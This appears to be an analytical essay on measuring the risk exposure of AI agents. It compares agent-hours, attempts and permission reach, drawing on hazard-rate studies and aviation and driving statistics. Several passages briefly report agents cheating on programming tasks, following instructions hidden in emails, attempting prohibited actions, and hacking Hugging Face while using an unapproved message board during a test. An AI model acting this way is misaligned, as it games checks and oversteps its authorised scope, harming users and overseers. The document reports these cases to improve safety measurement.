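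Both medians can be correct. Rapid7 looked at newly disclosed flaws, which are too recent to have a gap of several years. Heaton included old flaws, but CISA opened its catalogue only in November 2021, so a flaw from 2015 has a gap of at least six years even if attackers used it immediately. A listing date is also not the date of the first attack. The short median leaves out late attacks, the long one exaggerates the delay, and neither gives the hazard rate for a machine that remains unpatched.

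Even the starting date is uncertain. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 2026* that about 29% of the flaws first seen under attack in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were officially catalogued. But Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*) that some of these flaws had already appeared in public advisories, so not all were zero-days.

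As with software flaws, an AI dashboard should divide exposure time at important events. If a researcher publishes a prompt that makes payment agents send money to strangers, the dashboard should count the hours after publication separately. Nobody knows the publication date in advance, but if it is equally likely to fall on any day, the expected number of agents with an active permission at that moment is proportional to agent-hours. Total agent-hours are therefore a reasonable figure for planning for such surprises, although they describe the danger poorly after one has happened.

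### Whether AI agents fail at a constant rate

No public data show how the hazard rate of a real agent permission changes over months. The nearest evidence comes from tests of whether agents complete their tasks.

METR gives agents tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person takes, and finds that agents succeed less often on longer ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this is because each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time, which gives it a half-life like that of a radioactive substance. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task.

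If Ord's model is right, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data.

People did not fit the model as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord writes that a constant rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but halving the success rate every hour and a half gives 0.4%, so the gap is larger than Ord thought. This may be because people are better at recovering from their mistakes, but the human figures also combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

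In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption that an AI agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. Weibull curves fitted to METR's data had shape parameters below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Ord considered this convincing evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

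The difference matters most when users need high reliability. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, a constant hazard rate would make it 99% reliable on tasks that take about 52 seconds. With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6, that limit would be about three seconds. Ord adds that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% limit 20 times as long, so the true limit is unknown.

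A shape of 0.6 is below the threshold of 0.65, so it would also reverse the ranking of the two payment deployments, making B's many short windows riskier than A's long ones. But that conclusion depends on whether agents really become safer as they work.

### Falling danger or a mixture of tasks

The average hazard rate across a group of agents can fall even when no individual agent has become safer. Suppose half of a company's agents have a flaw that gives them a 10% chance of an incident per day, and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The company withdraws an agent's permission after its first incident. At the start, the average rate is about 5% a day. After 30 days, nearly all the flawed agents have lost their permission, and the average rate among the remaining agents is 0.5% a day.

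If each agent becomes safer as it works, restarting it every day repeats the dangerous early period. But if the agents differ in how safe they are, restarting one does no harm, and the company should look for the flawed ones.

Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, since some tasks are probably harder per minute than others. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it undermines the later conclusion. A Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 across many tasks is compatible with any shape of 0.6 or more within each task. The hazard within a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising, and more single runs would not show which.

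Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether risk grows in proportion to time. An agent that must succeed twice faces the task's cumulative hazard twice. In the Weibull model, its chance of doing so equals its chance of succeeding once on a similar task that is 2^(1/*k*) times as long. That multiple is 4 at *k* = 0.5, 2 at *k* = 1 and about 1.4 at *k* = 2.

For example, suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of single attempts at one-hour tasks, and succeeds on both of two attempts for 50% of those tasks. The analyst then finds the task length at which single attempts succeed 50% of the time. If that length is two hours, the hazard rate within tasks is constant. If it is four hours, the rate is falling, and if it is 1.4 hours, the rate is rising.

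Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's data, with about 41,600 and 24,000 runs. No model showed a clearly falling hazard rate in any of the main analyses. For the five strongest models in the older release, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the results pointed to a rising rate. They still did when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. This check matters because runs launched together may share a technical fault that makes the rate appear to rise.

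Results from the newer release are less clear. Nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising rate in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed completing. The method also relies on a long task being like a short one that continues for longer. If long tasks are instead hard in a different way, the results could mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. To settle this, Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several different lengths.

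Zhao's work removes the best reason for believing that agents become safer the longer they run, but it does not prove that they become more dangerous. METR's data therefore do not justify ranking B above A. The data also bear only indirectly on permissions, because METR measures human working time rather than hours of access, and because an agent can fail a task without harming anyone.

### Following agents step by step

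A more direct approach is to record when each failure happens. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two if they waited. Agents had 20 steps, and at each one they could take a reward of 1 and end the episode, or keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end.

The team ran 84,540 episodes with eight models. They estimated the hazard rate at each step from the agents that were still waiting, and treated agents that waited to the end as censored, meaning that observation stopped before they gave in. This method estimates the shape of the hazard from the data without assuming a Weibull curve.

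About 6.2% of agents took the reward at the first step. Over the other 19 steps, the rate among those still waiting averaged about 0.7% per step. These figures allow a version of the short-window comparison with real data. A 20-step episode produced an average of 0.18 early claims. If agents behaved the same way at the start of every episode, 20 one-step episodes would produce 1.23, about seven times as many over the same number of steps.

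The average hides large differences between models. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had a low and nearly flat hazard rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 tended to fail early, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second period of danger late in the episode. Part of the fall in the combined rate therefore comes from mixing models, as in the example of the flawed agents. A dashboard that used one curve for all of these models would be wrong for most of them.

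Instructions also had a strong effect. Telling an agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of giving in at any step by 8.65. An hour under one set of instructions may therefore be much more dangerous than an hour under another, even for the same model after the same amount of running time.

Taking a virtual marshmallow is not a harm, and the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The experiment is mainly useful for showing that researchers can measure an agent's hazard curve if they record every step. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that safety evaluations rarely keep the necessary data on each attempt and its outcome.

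### Weighting the hours

If some hours are more dangerous than others, a company can give them more weight:

expected incidents = *h* × Σ (weight × agent-hours)

Here *h* is the hazard rate in ordinary conditions, which have a weight of 1. An hour with a weight of 50 is 50 times as dangerous. As with the plain total, *h* cancels out of any comparison in which it is the same on both sides.

Suppose 1,000 agents use a payment tool with a hidden flaw. The flaw becomes public after 60 days, and each day of exposure is then 50 times as dangerous. The company repairs half the agents two days after disclosure and the other half at ten days. The table compares this with repairing all of them at two days.

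| | Half repaired late | All repaired in two days | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-days before disclosure | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0% |
| Agent-days after disclosure | 6,000 | 2,000 | 67% |
| Plain total | 66,000 | 62,000 | 6% |
| Weighted total | 360,000 | 160,000 | 56% |

The plain total makes the faster repair look almost worthless, although on these assumptions it prevents more than half of the expected incidents.

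Smoking researchers use weights as well, though the benefit is sometimes small. *Evaluating eight smoking metrics for modelling survival in non-small cell lung cancer* compared eight measures in 28,702 patients. The best was years of smoking multiplied by the logarithm of daily cigarettes plus one. This measure gives half a pack a day for 40 years 2.6 times the weight of two packs a day for ten years. But the square root of pack-years had the same estimated effect on survival. The study examined survival after diagnosis, so its weights may not suit the risk of getting cancer.

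To estimate good weights, a company needs to know not only what permissions it granted but also when each window opened and closed, when events that could change the danger occurred, such as a model update or the publication of an attack, and when each incident happened. It also needs enough incidents for a precise estimate. With ten incidents in ordinary hours and ten in risky hours, the estimated weight could be too high or too low by a factor of about 2.4. With three in each, the factor is about five. A company with three wrong payments a month would take a long time to collect enough, so it may do better to pool records with other companies or run repeated tests.

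Weights can also go out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. A weight based on attacks in 2024 could be far too low for the first day after a disclosure in 2026.

Adding up each agent's weighted hours leaves out some dangers that arise when agents interact. An agent that reads email from strangers may be fairly safe, and so may an agent that can make payments. But if the first can send instructions to the second, a stranger may be able to steal money. The company would therefore need to count the hours when both permissions are active as a separate hazard.

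Until a company can estimate weights for different hours, it can report them in separate groups, such as hours before and after an attack method became public, or hours with permissions less than a day old and more than a year old. Readers could then see whether a fall in the total came from the hours they worry about most.

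## Whether hours, attempts or authority is the right unit for agents

Hours are an uneven unit for agents even when weighted by how dangerous they are, because an agent can be idle for one hour and very busy the next. Some researchers therefore prefer to count an agent's actions, and others to measure how much damage its permissions would let it do.

### Counting payments instead of hours

Suppose that every agent in the two payment deployments makes 20 payments a day, whether it has the permission around the clock (A) or for 20 minutes a day (B). Over 30 days, that gives

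A: 200 × 20 × 30 = 120,000 payments

B: 1,000 × 20 × 30 = 600,000 payments

A has 14.4 times as many agent-hours as B, but B makes five times as many payments, so switching from hours to payments reverses their ranking. B makes 60 payments per agent-hour, while A averages fewer than one.

The right ranking depends on the hazard. If the password to the payment system leaks, outsiders can use it whenever it works, even while the agent is idle. That danger grows with time, so A is worse. An agent's own errors, such as misreading an invoice, increase with the number of payments, which makes B worse for that hazard.

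A company that faces both hazards can add them:

expected incidents = (rate per agent-hour × agent-hours) + (rate per payment × payments)

With one theft per 100,000 agent-hours and one error per 100,000 payments, the expected number of incidents is 1.44 + 1.20 = 2.64 for A and 0.10 + 6.00 = 6.10 for B. A is riskier only if the theft rate per agent-hour is more than about 3.6 times the error rate per payment. The company therefore needs only a rough estimate of the ratio between the two rates to rank the deployments.

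Some hazards don't scale with hours or payments. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in emails is in danger only when it reads such an email. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, planted hazards like this in simulated apps and defined exposure as the share of runs in which the planted text reached the agent. Suppose an agent reads a hidden instruction in 60% of runs and follows it in 9% of all runs. Its failure rate per exposed run is 15%, which better predicts what would happen in a busier inbox.

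Two attempts at the same task can carry very different risks. In tests of 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when researchers planted four hazards around each task. Thirteen models had four tries at each task, and for 12 of them, the best of four tries with the hazards was worse than a single try without them.

Data on real use show that an agent's running time is only loosely related to how much work it does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, its programming agent, typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops. In early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of these turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Anthropic calls duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because a better model can finish the same work sooner and several subagents can split it between them.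 Either change would shorten running time without necessarily reducing the number of risky actions.

Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests from customer-built agents belong to the same session, so it counts tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. In a sample of 998,481 calls, Claude judged about 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, to be irreversible. A dashboard could show irreversible calls separately, since an email to a customer deserves more attention than a file the agent can restore. But counting actions is biased, because an agent that edits a file 500 times would outweigh one that makes a single large bank transfer. Anthropic says its sample over-represents deployments that make many calls in a row, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering.

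### Flights and flight-hours

Aviation has faced the same choice of unit for longer. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports accidents per million flights, which Airbus considers more relevant to trends than yearly counts. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) also uses departures but includes total flight-hours, so readers can calculate both rates. In 2025 there were 36 accidents in 33.1 million departures and 78.3 million flight-hours.

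| | Average since 1959 | 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million departures | 2.22 | 1.09 | −51% |
| Accidents per million flight-hours | 1.13 | 0.46 | −59% |

The hourly rate has improved more because flights have become longer. They averaged 2.0 hours over the whole period and 2.4 hours in 2025. An airline that replaced one-hour flights with ten-hour flights could cut its hourly accident rate by 90% without making any flight safer.

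Flights are usually a better unit than hours because the danger is concentrated at the ends of a journey. *Landing The Most Dangerous Phase of Flight* (Thomas, 2018) gives Boeing's figures for 2007 to 2016. Final approach and landing took up about 5% of flight time but had 48% of fatal accidents, while cruising took up 57% of the time and had 11%. Per hour, approach and landing were about 50 times as dangerous as cruising. An extra hour of cruising adds little risk to a flight, just as leaving a payment agent idle for an extra hour adds little risk of a wrong payment.

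Counting deaths instead of accidents changes each flight phase's share of the risk. In Boeing's figures for the decade to 2013, which the Flight Safety Foundation summarises, cruise had 10% of fatal accidents but 20% of deaths on board. Passengers deciding whether to board a plane may prefer a rate per boarding. MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports Arnold Barnett's estimate of one death per 13.7 million passenger boardings in 2018 to 2022.

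Sometimes the choice of unit doesn't change the conclusion. A report from Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, compares airlines with other transport by passenger mile, trip, hour of exposure, year and lifetime. According to Travel Agent Central's *How Flying Measures Up Against Everyday Risks*, airline travel was safest on every measure. A company whose agents ranked the same by hours and by actions could be similarly confident in the ranking. The payment deployments rank differently by the two units, so someone has to decide which hazard matters more.

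A flight in aviation is a more clearly defined unit than an agent's "attempt", which could be one tool call, one exchange with a user or a whole task.

### A model based on attempts

Mohamed Aly Bouke has developed the most complete model of attempts as exposure, in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*. An agent works on a task and has a budget of *K* attempts. Each attempt can end the run in one of three ways:

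- The agent completes the task as approved, with probability *s*.
- The agent stops safely by reporting that the task is impossible or asking a person for help, with probability *g*.
- The agent causes an effect outside its approved scope, with probability *e*.

Otherwise the run continues. An out-of-scope action that the environment blocks does not end the run, so the agent may try again. A monitor that can shut the agent down adds a fourth ending, with probability *d*. The chance that a run ends at a given attempt is then *h* = *s* + *g* + *e* + *d*.

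To cause an out-of-scope effect at attempt *t*, the agent must first get through all the earlier attempts without the run ending. The probability of such an effect within the budget is therefore

*F(K)* = Σ *e(t)* × [1 − *h(1)*] × … × [1 − *h(t − 1)*]

where the sum runs from the first attempt to attempt *K*. If the probabilities stay constant, this becomes

*F(K)* = (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

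As the budget grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so *F(K)* approaches a ceiling of *e*/*h*. The ceiling is the share of endings that are out-of-scope effects. Someone who will accept a probability of at most *p* can rearrange the formula to find the largest safe budget:

*K* = ln(1 − *p* × *h*/*e*) / ln(1 − *h*), rounded down

If *p* is at or above the ceiling, no budget is too large.

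Bouke gives an example of two agents that each have ten attempts at a task, with no safe stopping or monitor. One has a 1% chance per attempt of completing the task and a 1% chance of an out-of-scope effect. For the other, both chances are 10%.

| | 1% agent | 10% agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 50% | 50% |
| Out-of-scope effect within ten attempts | 9.1% | 44.6% |
| Average number of attempts made | 9.1 | 4.5 |
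| Largest budget for a 5% limit | 5 | 0 |

The paper gives 0.092 for the first agent, but the formula gives 0.0915, or about 9.1%. At each attempt, each agent is as likely to overstep as to complete the task, so both have the same ceiling. They differ only in how quickly their runs end. The slower agent would need about 110 attempts to reach 44.6%, so a ten-attempt test would make it look much safer than it would be if allowed more attempts.

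The third row of the table matters for a dashboard. Bouke treats the budget as the exposure, but the basic formula for expected incidents works better with the attempts that agents actually make. The first agent averages 9.1 attempts with a 1% risk each, and the second averages 4.5 with a 10% risk each. Multiplying attempts by risk gives the probabilities in the second row. Using the full budget of ten would overstate the second agent's risk, because on average it makes fewer than half of those attempts.

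### Stopping safely

Safe stopping can lower the ceiling on total risk as well as slow the approach to it. If the 1% agent has a further 8% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, its ceiling falls from 50% to 10%. Someone who will accept a 10% risk could allow at most 11 attempts before the change, but needs no limit after it, as long as the probabilities stay constant.

Impossible tasks are the worst case. If an agent cannot complete its task, never stops safely and has no monitor, the probability that it eventually oversteps approaches 100% as it keeps trying, however small the chance per attempt. An hour spent on such a task adds the same exposure time as an hour spent on an easy one.

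There is some evidence that agents cheat less when they have a way to stop. Bouke cites a benchmark of contradictory programming tasks on which GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could flag a task for a person. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the model stopping safely and how much from the new option making it less inclined to cheat.

The model also separates the agent's behaviour from the environment's protection by defining *e* as the chance that the agent tries something out of scope multiplied by the chance that the environment fails to prevent it. In one experiment that Bouke cites, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only three. In another, there were attempts in 82% of runs and successes in 41%. An incident count would include only the successes. If the first agent moved to a system with weaker protection, its three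 incidents could become 23 without any change in its behaviour.

### Several agents at once

If *N* agents each have a budget of *K* attempts and their runs are independent, the probability that at least one causes an out-of-scope effect is

1 − [1 − *F(K)*]^*N*

Five agents like the 1% agent, each with ten attempts, have a combined risk of 38%, compared with 32% for a single agent with all 50 attempts. The single agent is safer because it stops once it completes the task, while each of the five continues even if another has already completed it. The same number of permitted attempts can therefore carry different risks depending on how a company divides them among agents.

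Independence is a strong assumption. The agents may run on the same model, share an environment or face the same impossible task, so that if one oversteps, the others probably will too. Without independence, Bouke shows only that the probability of at least one agent overstepping lies between the probability for a single agent and *N* times that. For the five agents, the range is 9% to 46%. It can be wider if agents share what they learn, because this could change their chances of completing the task, stopping or overstepping.

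*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes a related argument about companies that rely on the same underlying model. In its mathematical framework, a flaw in that model is a common shock whose contribution to the worst losses does not shrink as the number of agents grows. An expected total can hide this, because a thousand agents that each fail once in a thousand days average one failure a day whether they fail independently or all on the same day.

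### What the published records contain

Bouke checked whether 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of AI agents, dated between January 2025 and September 2026, recorded the information needed to use the model. None of the evaluations did.

Even after Bouke had standardised the terms, the evaluations used 17 different units of attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time. A failure rate of 2% per attempt in one paper may therefore not be comparable with 2% in another. Some evaluations define an attempt by the clock, so their attempt counts are also measures of time.

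Seventy-nine evaluations also did not separate running out of attempts from failing. A run that reaches its limit is censored, because its eventual outcome is not observed. Suppose two tests each report out-of-scope effects in 9% of runs. In the first, every other run finished within two attempts. In the second, 82% of runs were still going when they reached the limit of ten. Raising the limit to 100 would change nothing in the first test, but at a constant rate it would raise the figure in the second to about 43%. Readers cannot tell these tests apart if a report counts all unfinished runs as failures.

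Only 26 evaluations treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 20 of those also recorded out-of-scope effects or rule-breaking solutions. Ninety evaluations did not state whether the agents knew their budget. An agent that knows it has one attempt left may behave differently, so results with a limit of ten attempts may not apply to a limit of 50.

The incident reports had similar gaps. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect, but the reports did not record how many other attempts it had blocked. Nine reports did not show whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules, and five did not record whether the agent tried to stop.

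These counts are approximate. Bouke designed both the model and the audit, and a second reader agreed on the unit of attempt in only half of a sample of 30 evaluations, though that disagreement supports the complaint about unclear units. Even after resolving every doubt in the evaluations' favor, Bouke found none with step-by-step records that met all the conditions.

The audit still extracted one striking figure from the case in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on an unapproved message board, 93% came from those 198. The ratio between the rates of discussion for never-solved and solved tasks is

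(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47

The total number of tasks discussed cancels out. If the agents had discussed 100 tasks, for example, they would have covered 93 of the 198 never-solved tasks, or 47%, and 1% of the others.

Agents may have made far more attempts at each never-solved task, so each attempt may have been less than 47 times as dangerous. OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts, but if agents made ten times as many per never-solved task, the ratio per attempt would be 4.7. The figure is good evidence that a dashboard should track impossible tasks separately, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from longer exposure.

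Even a standard definition of an attempt would not account for how much reasoning effort the agent uses. Bouke reads OpenAI's data as showing that roughly 0% of agents used the message board at the three lowest effort settings and about 7% did at the highest. Another study found no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs at either low or maximum effort. The two findings may not conflict, because that study's test environment blocked the prohibited tools.

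### Authority instead of duration

A rival view is that what an agent is allowed to do matters more than its running time or number of attempts. NHIMG, a trade publisher on the security of non-human accounts, argues in *Why do AI agents create new risk even when they are short-lived?* that companies should judge an agent by its "blast radius". A 90-second task can still do permanent damage if the agent has broad access.

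This objection is sound against counting running time, but weaker against counting how long access lasts. NHIMG itself advises companies to revoke credentials when a task is complete, because an agent's access can remain after the agent is gone. Agent-hours would include that leftover access if the company kept counting until the credentials stopped working.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as everything that one mistake or break-in can reach before someone has to authorise a further step. That includes files, networks and other services that will act on the agent's behalf. A list of the agent's official tools could therefore leave out much of its authority.

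Nagaraj and Lee define expected harm as the probability of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and the blast radius. They adapt this from the formula banks use for expected losses on loans, replacing the amount a borrower owes at default with blast radius. "Exposure" in banking means the amount at stake, which may be one reason security staff and statisticians misunderstand each other when they use the word.

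The payment deployments show why authority should be measured separately. Suppose each agent in A can pay out at most $500 a day, and each agent in B at most $10,000. "Dollar-hours" in the table are each agent's daily limit multiplied by the hours it has permission to make payments, added up over the month.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 144,000 | 10,000 |
| Payments | 120,000 | 600,000 |
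| Most the agents could pay out in a day | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Dollar-hours | 72 million | 100 million |

The best argument against relying on time alone for a fast agent is that the agent could use up its daily limit in seconds. If the company cut B's window from 20 minutes to ten, it would halve B's agent-hours and dollar-hours, but B could still lose $10 million in a day. Lowering the payment limit would reduce that possible loss.

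Authority has the opposite weakness. The largest possible daily loss is the same whether a permission lasts a day or a year, and it gives no indication of how likely the loss is. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a score with this limitation:

score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool access

The formula has no term for time, so an agent that holds a dangerous permission for one approved task gets the same score as an otherwise identical agent that keeps it permanently. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), an analysis of an AI agent system, accounts for time by combining the probability of a successful attack with the share of resources an attacker could reach, the extra privileges they could gain and how long the weakness remains exploitable.

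### Choosing the weights

A company could combine time and authority by multiplying each agent-hour by a weight for the reach of the agent's permission. A payment limit provides a natural weight, but permission to delete files or read medical records does not. *SoK* suggests scoring permissions by how much confidential information an agent could leak with them and whether the effects would stay within one user's session or spread to other customers.

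*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) counts the risky tools an agent can see at each step. A plain count gives transferring money the same weight as editing a calendar, so the paper adds a second total weighted by severity. Because a company could score perfectly on both totals by blocking every tool, the paper also reports how often the agent could see the tool it needed next and how many authorised tasks failed because a needed tool never appeared.

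A lower authority score does not always mean lower risk, because too little access can also cause mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a year of agent deployments inside a company. Broad permissions had allowed small mistakes to do a lot of damage, but agents with very narrow permissions made decisions based on incomplete information.

The choice of weights can also change how large a difference appears. *CreepScope* measured the excess access of simulated agents that had every available permission. Storage tasks had about 5% more excess access than cloud tasks on the plain count, and 42% more with risk weights. The ranking of the main permission policies stayed the same. Yu and colleagues treat the weighted figures as a sensitivity check, not a calibrated estimate of harm, and prefer the plain count as the main measure because readers can use it without accepting the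 researchers' judgement of risk. A dashboard could likewise publish both totals and the weights.

Measuring an agent's exposure would also require knowing when its authority changed. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a versioned inventory of what each agent can access, remember and change, which would flag events such as the addition of a destructive tool or the loss of logging. If each version were dated, the inventory would also show how many hours an agent spent at each level of authority.

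### Permissions that nobody uses

The three units differ most on unused permissions. If an agent is permitted to make payments but never tries to, a count of attempts gives it no payment exposure. Agent-hours and measures of authority both count its exposure in full.

Dormant permissions may be very common. The software company Oso and the security firm Cyera analysed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers. According to SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*, 96% of the permissions went unused over 90 days, and 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data. NHIMG's *AI agent permissions expose dormant access at enterprise scale* argues that this access becomes usable as soon as an agent inherits it, because software can continuously exercise permissions that a person would rarely use.

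The argument is plausible, but the figures come from companies with products to sell, and they describe people rather than agents. They indicate how much access an agent might inherit from a worker's account, but not how often the agent would use it or how many companies give agents a worker's full access.

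## What a period without incidents can show

An agent that can make payments may go a month without a wrong payment because it is reliable, because it was lucky or because it hardly ran. The incident count is zero in all three cases. The exposure shows whether the agent hardly ran, and how high its true incident rate could be if it was only lucky.

### The rule of three

Suppose that incidents happen independently and at a constant hazard rate *h*. Over *n* agent-hours, the probability of having none is e^(−*hn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for *h*:

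e^(−*hn*) = 0.05

*h* = −ln(0.05) / *n* = 2.996 / *n*

Statisticians round this to 3/*n* and call it the rule of three. The table applies it to three records without incidents. The last column shows how many incidents each bound would allow in a month of deployment A, the earlier example in which 200 agents hold a payment permission 24 hours a day.

| Agent-hours with no incidents | 95% upper bound on the rate | Expected incidents in A's next month, at that bound |
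|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 per 333 agent-hours | 432 |
| 144,000 | 1 per 48,000 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 per 333,000 | 0.43 |

A dashboard would show zero incidents in each case, but the highest incident rate compatible with the first record is 1,000 times the highest rate compatible with the last. Deployment A would need about seven months to reach a million agent-hours, while Deployment B, which adds 10,000 a month, would need more than eight years.

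The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, the same exposure would produce no incidents less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

As the middle row of the table shows, the bound after any clean period is three expected incidents over another period with the same exposure, regardless of the period's length. That may be good enough for wrong payments. But a company that will accept only a 1% chance per year of some severe harm would need about 300 clean years at the same level of use to show that it meets that limit.

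If use doubles every year, next year will contain about as much exposure as all previous years combined. Even a record of no incidents since launch would then be compatible with three expected incidents next year.

The rule also assumes that future conditions will resemble those already observed. A million agents running for one hour accumulate a million agent-hours, but even if no incidents occur, we learn little about how the agents would respond to an attack invented the following week.

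### Testing software for rare failures

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Software that just meets this limit fails about once every ten billion hours on average, so testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for a failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years on average.

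*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the aviation standard of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A requirement this strict can be reasonable, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

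AI agents can build up exposure time much faster than aircraft. A million copies would run for a total of ten billion hours in about 14 months. But at Butler and Finelli's target rate, they would cause about one failure in that time, so customers would be exposed to the danger while the company gathered evidence to rule it out.

Finding and fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report data from tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken about 70 times that long. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fix removes a smaller share of the risk. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each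 caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A fix can also introduce a new fault. The only way to rule this out by observation is to run the new version for a long time, so the old version's clean record does not fully apply to it. An AI company that changes the model behind its agents every quarter has the same problem.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. They doubt that this would help much in practice, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone has to check whether each answer is right.

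The exception could be useful for payment agents. By the rule of three, 300,000 test payments without an error would put the error rate below one per 100,000 payments. If each test takes ten seconds, 100 copies of the agent could finish in under nine hours. But the result would apply only to invoices like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers cannot use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another, and a fraudster will deliberately send invoices that the testers didn't think of.

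Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that engineers who don't try may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the older papers, which are pessimistic mainly about measuring extremely low failure rates.

### 275 million miles

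Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, it would have to drive

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. At the time, Google's fleet had covered 1.3 million miles.

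That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet whose true death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it was safer. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the same test would take 161 million miles. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

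Waymo has since put its cars into service, and by the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, almost the minimum distance. Multiplying Waymo's published rates by that distance shows what we can conclude from its record. The expected deaths in the last row are based on Kalra and Paddock's national rate, and the other rows use Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers in the same cities.

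| Outcome | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Clearly fewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | Yes |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | Yes |
| Head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | No |
| Deaths | 3 | At least 2 | No |

The evidence on injuries is strong, even for serious injuries, where Waymo had only three crashes. Given that count, the expected number could plausibly be as high as about nine, which would still be 85% below the benchmark. An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. But in Austin, where the sample was small, it found 4% more police-reportable crashes than human drivers had.

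By the rule of three, observing no crashes in a city rules out only expected counts above three. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Austin, where human drivers would have had about 3.6, so the result narrowly rules out a crash rate as high as theirs. Its zero in Atlanta does not, because the expected number for human drivers there was no more than three.

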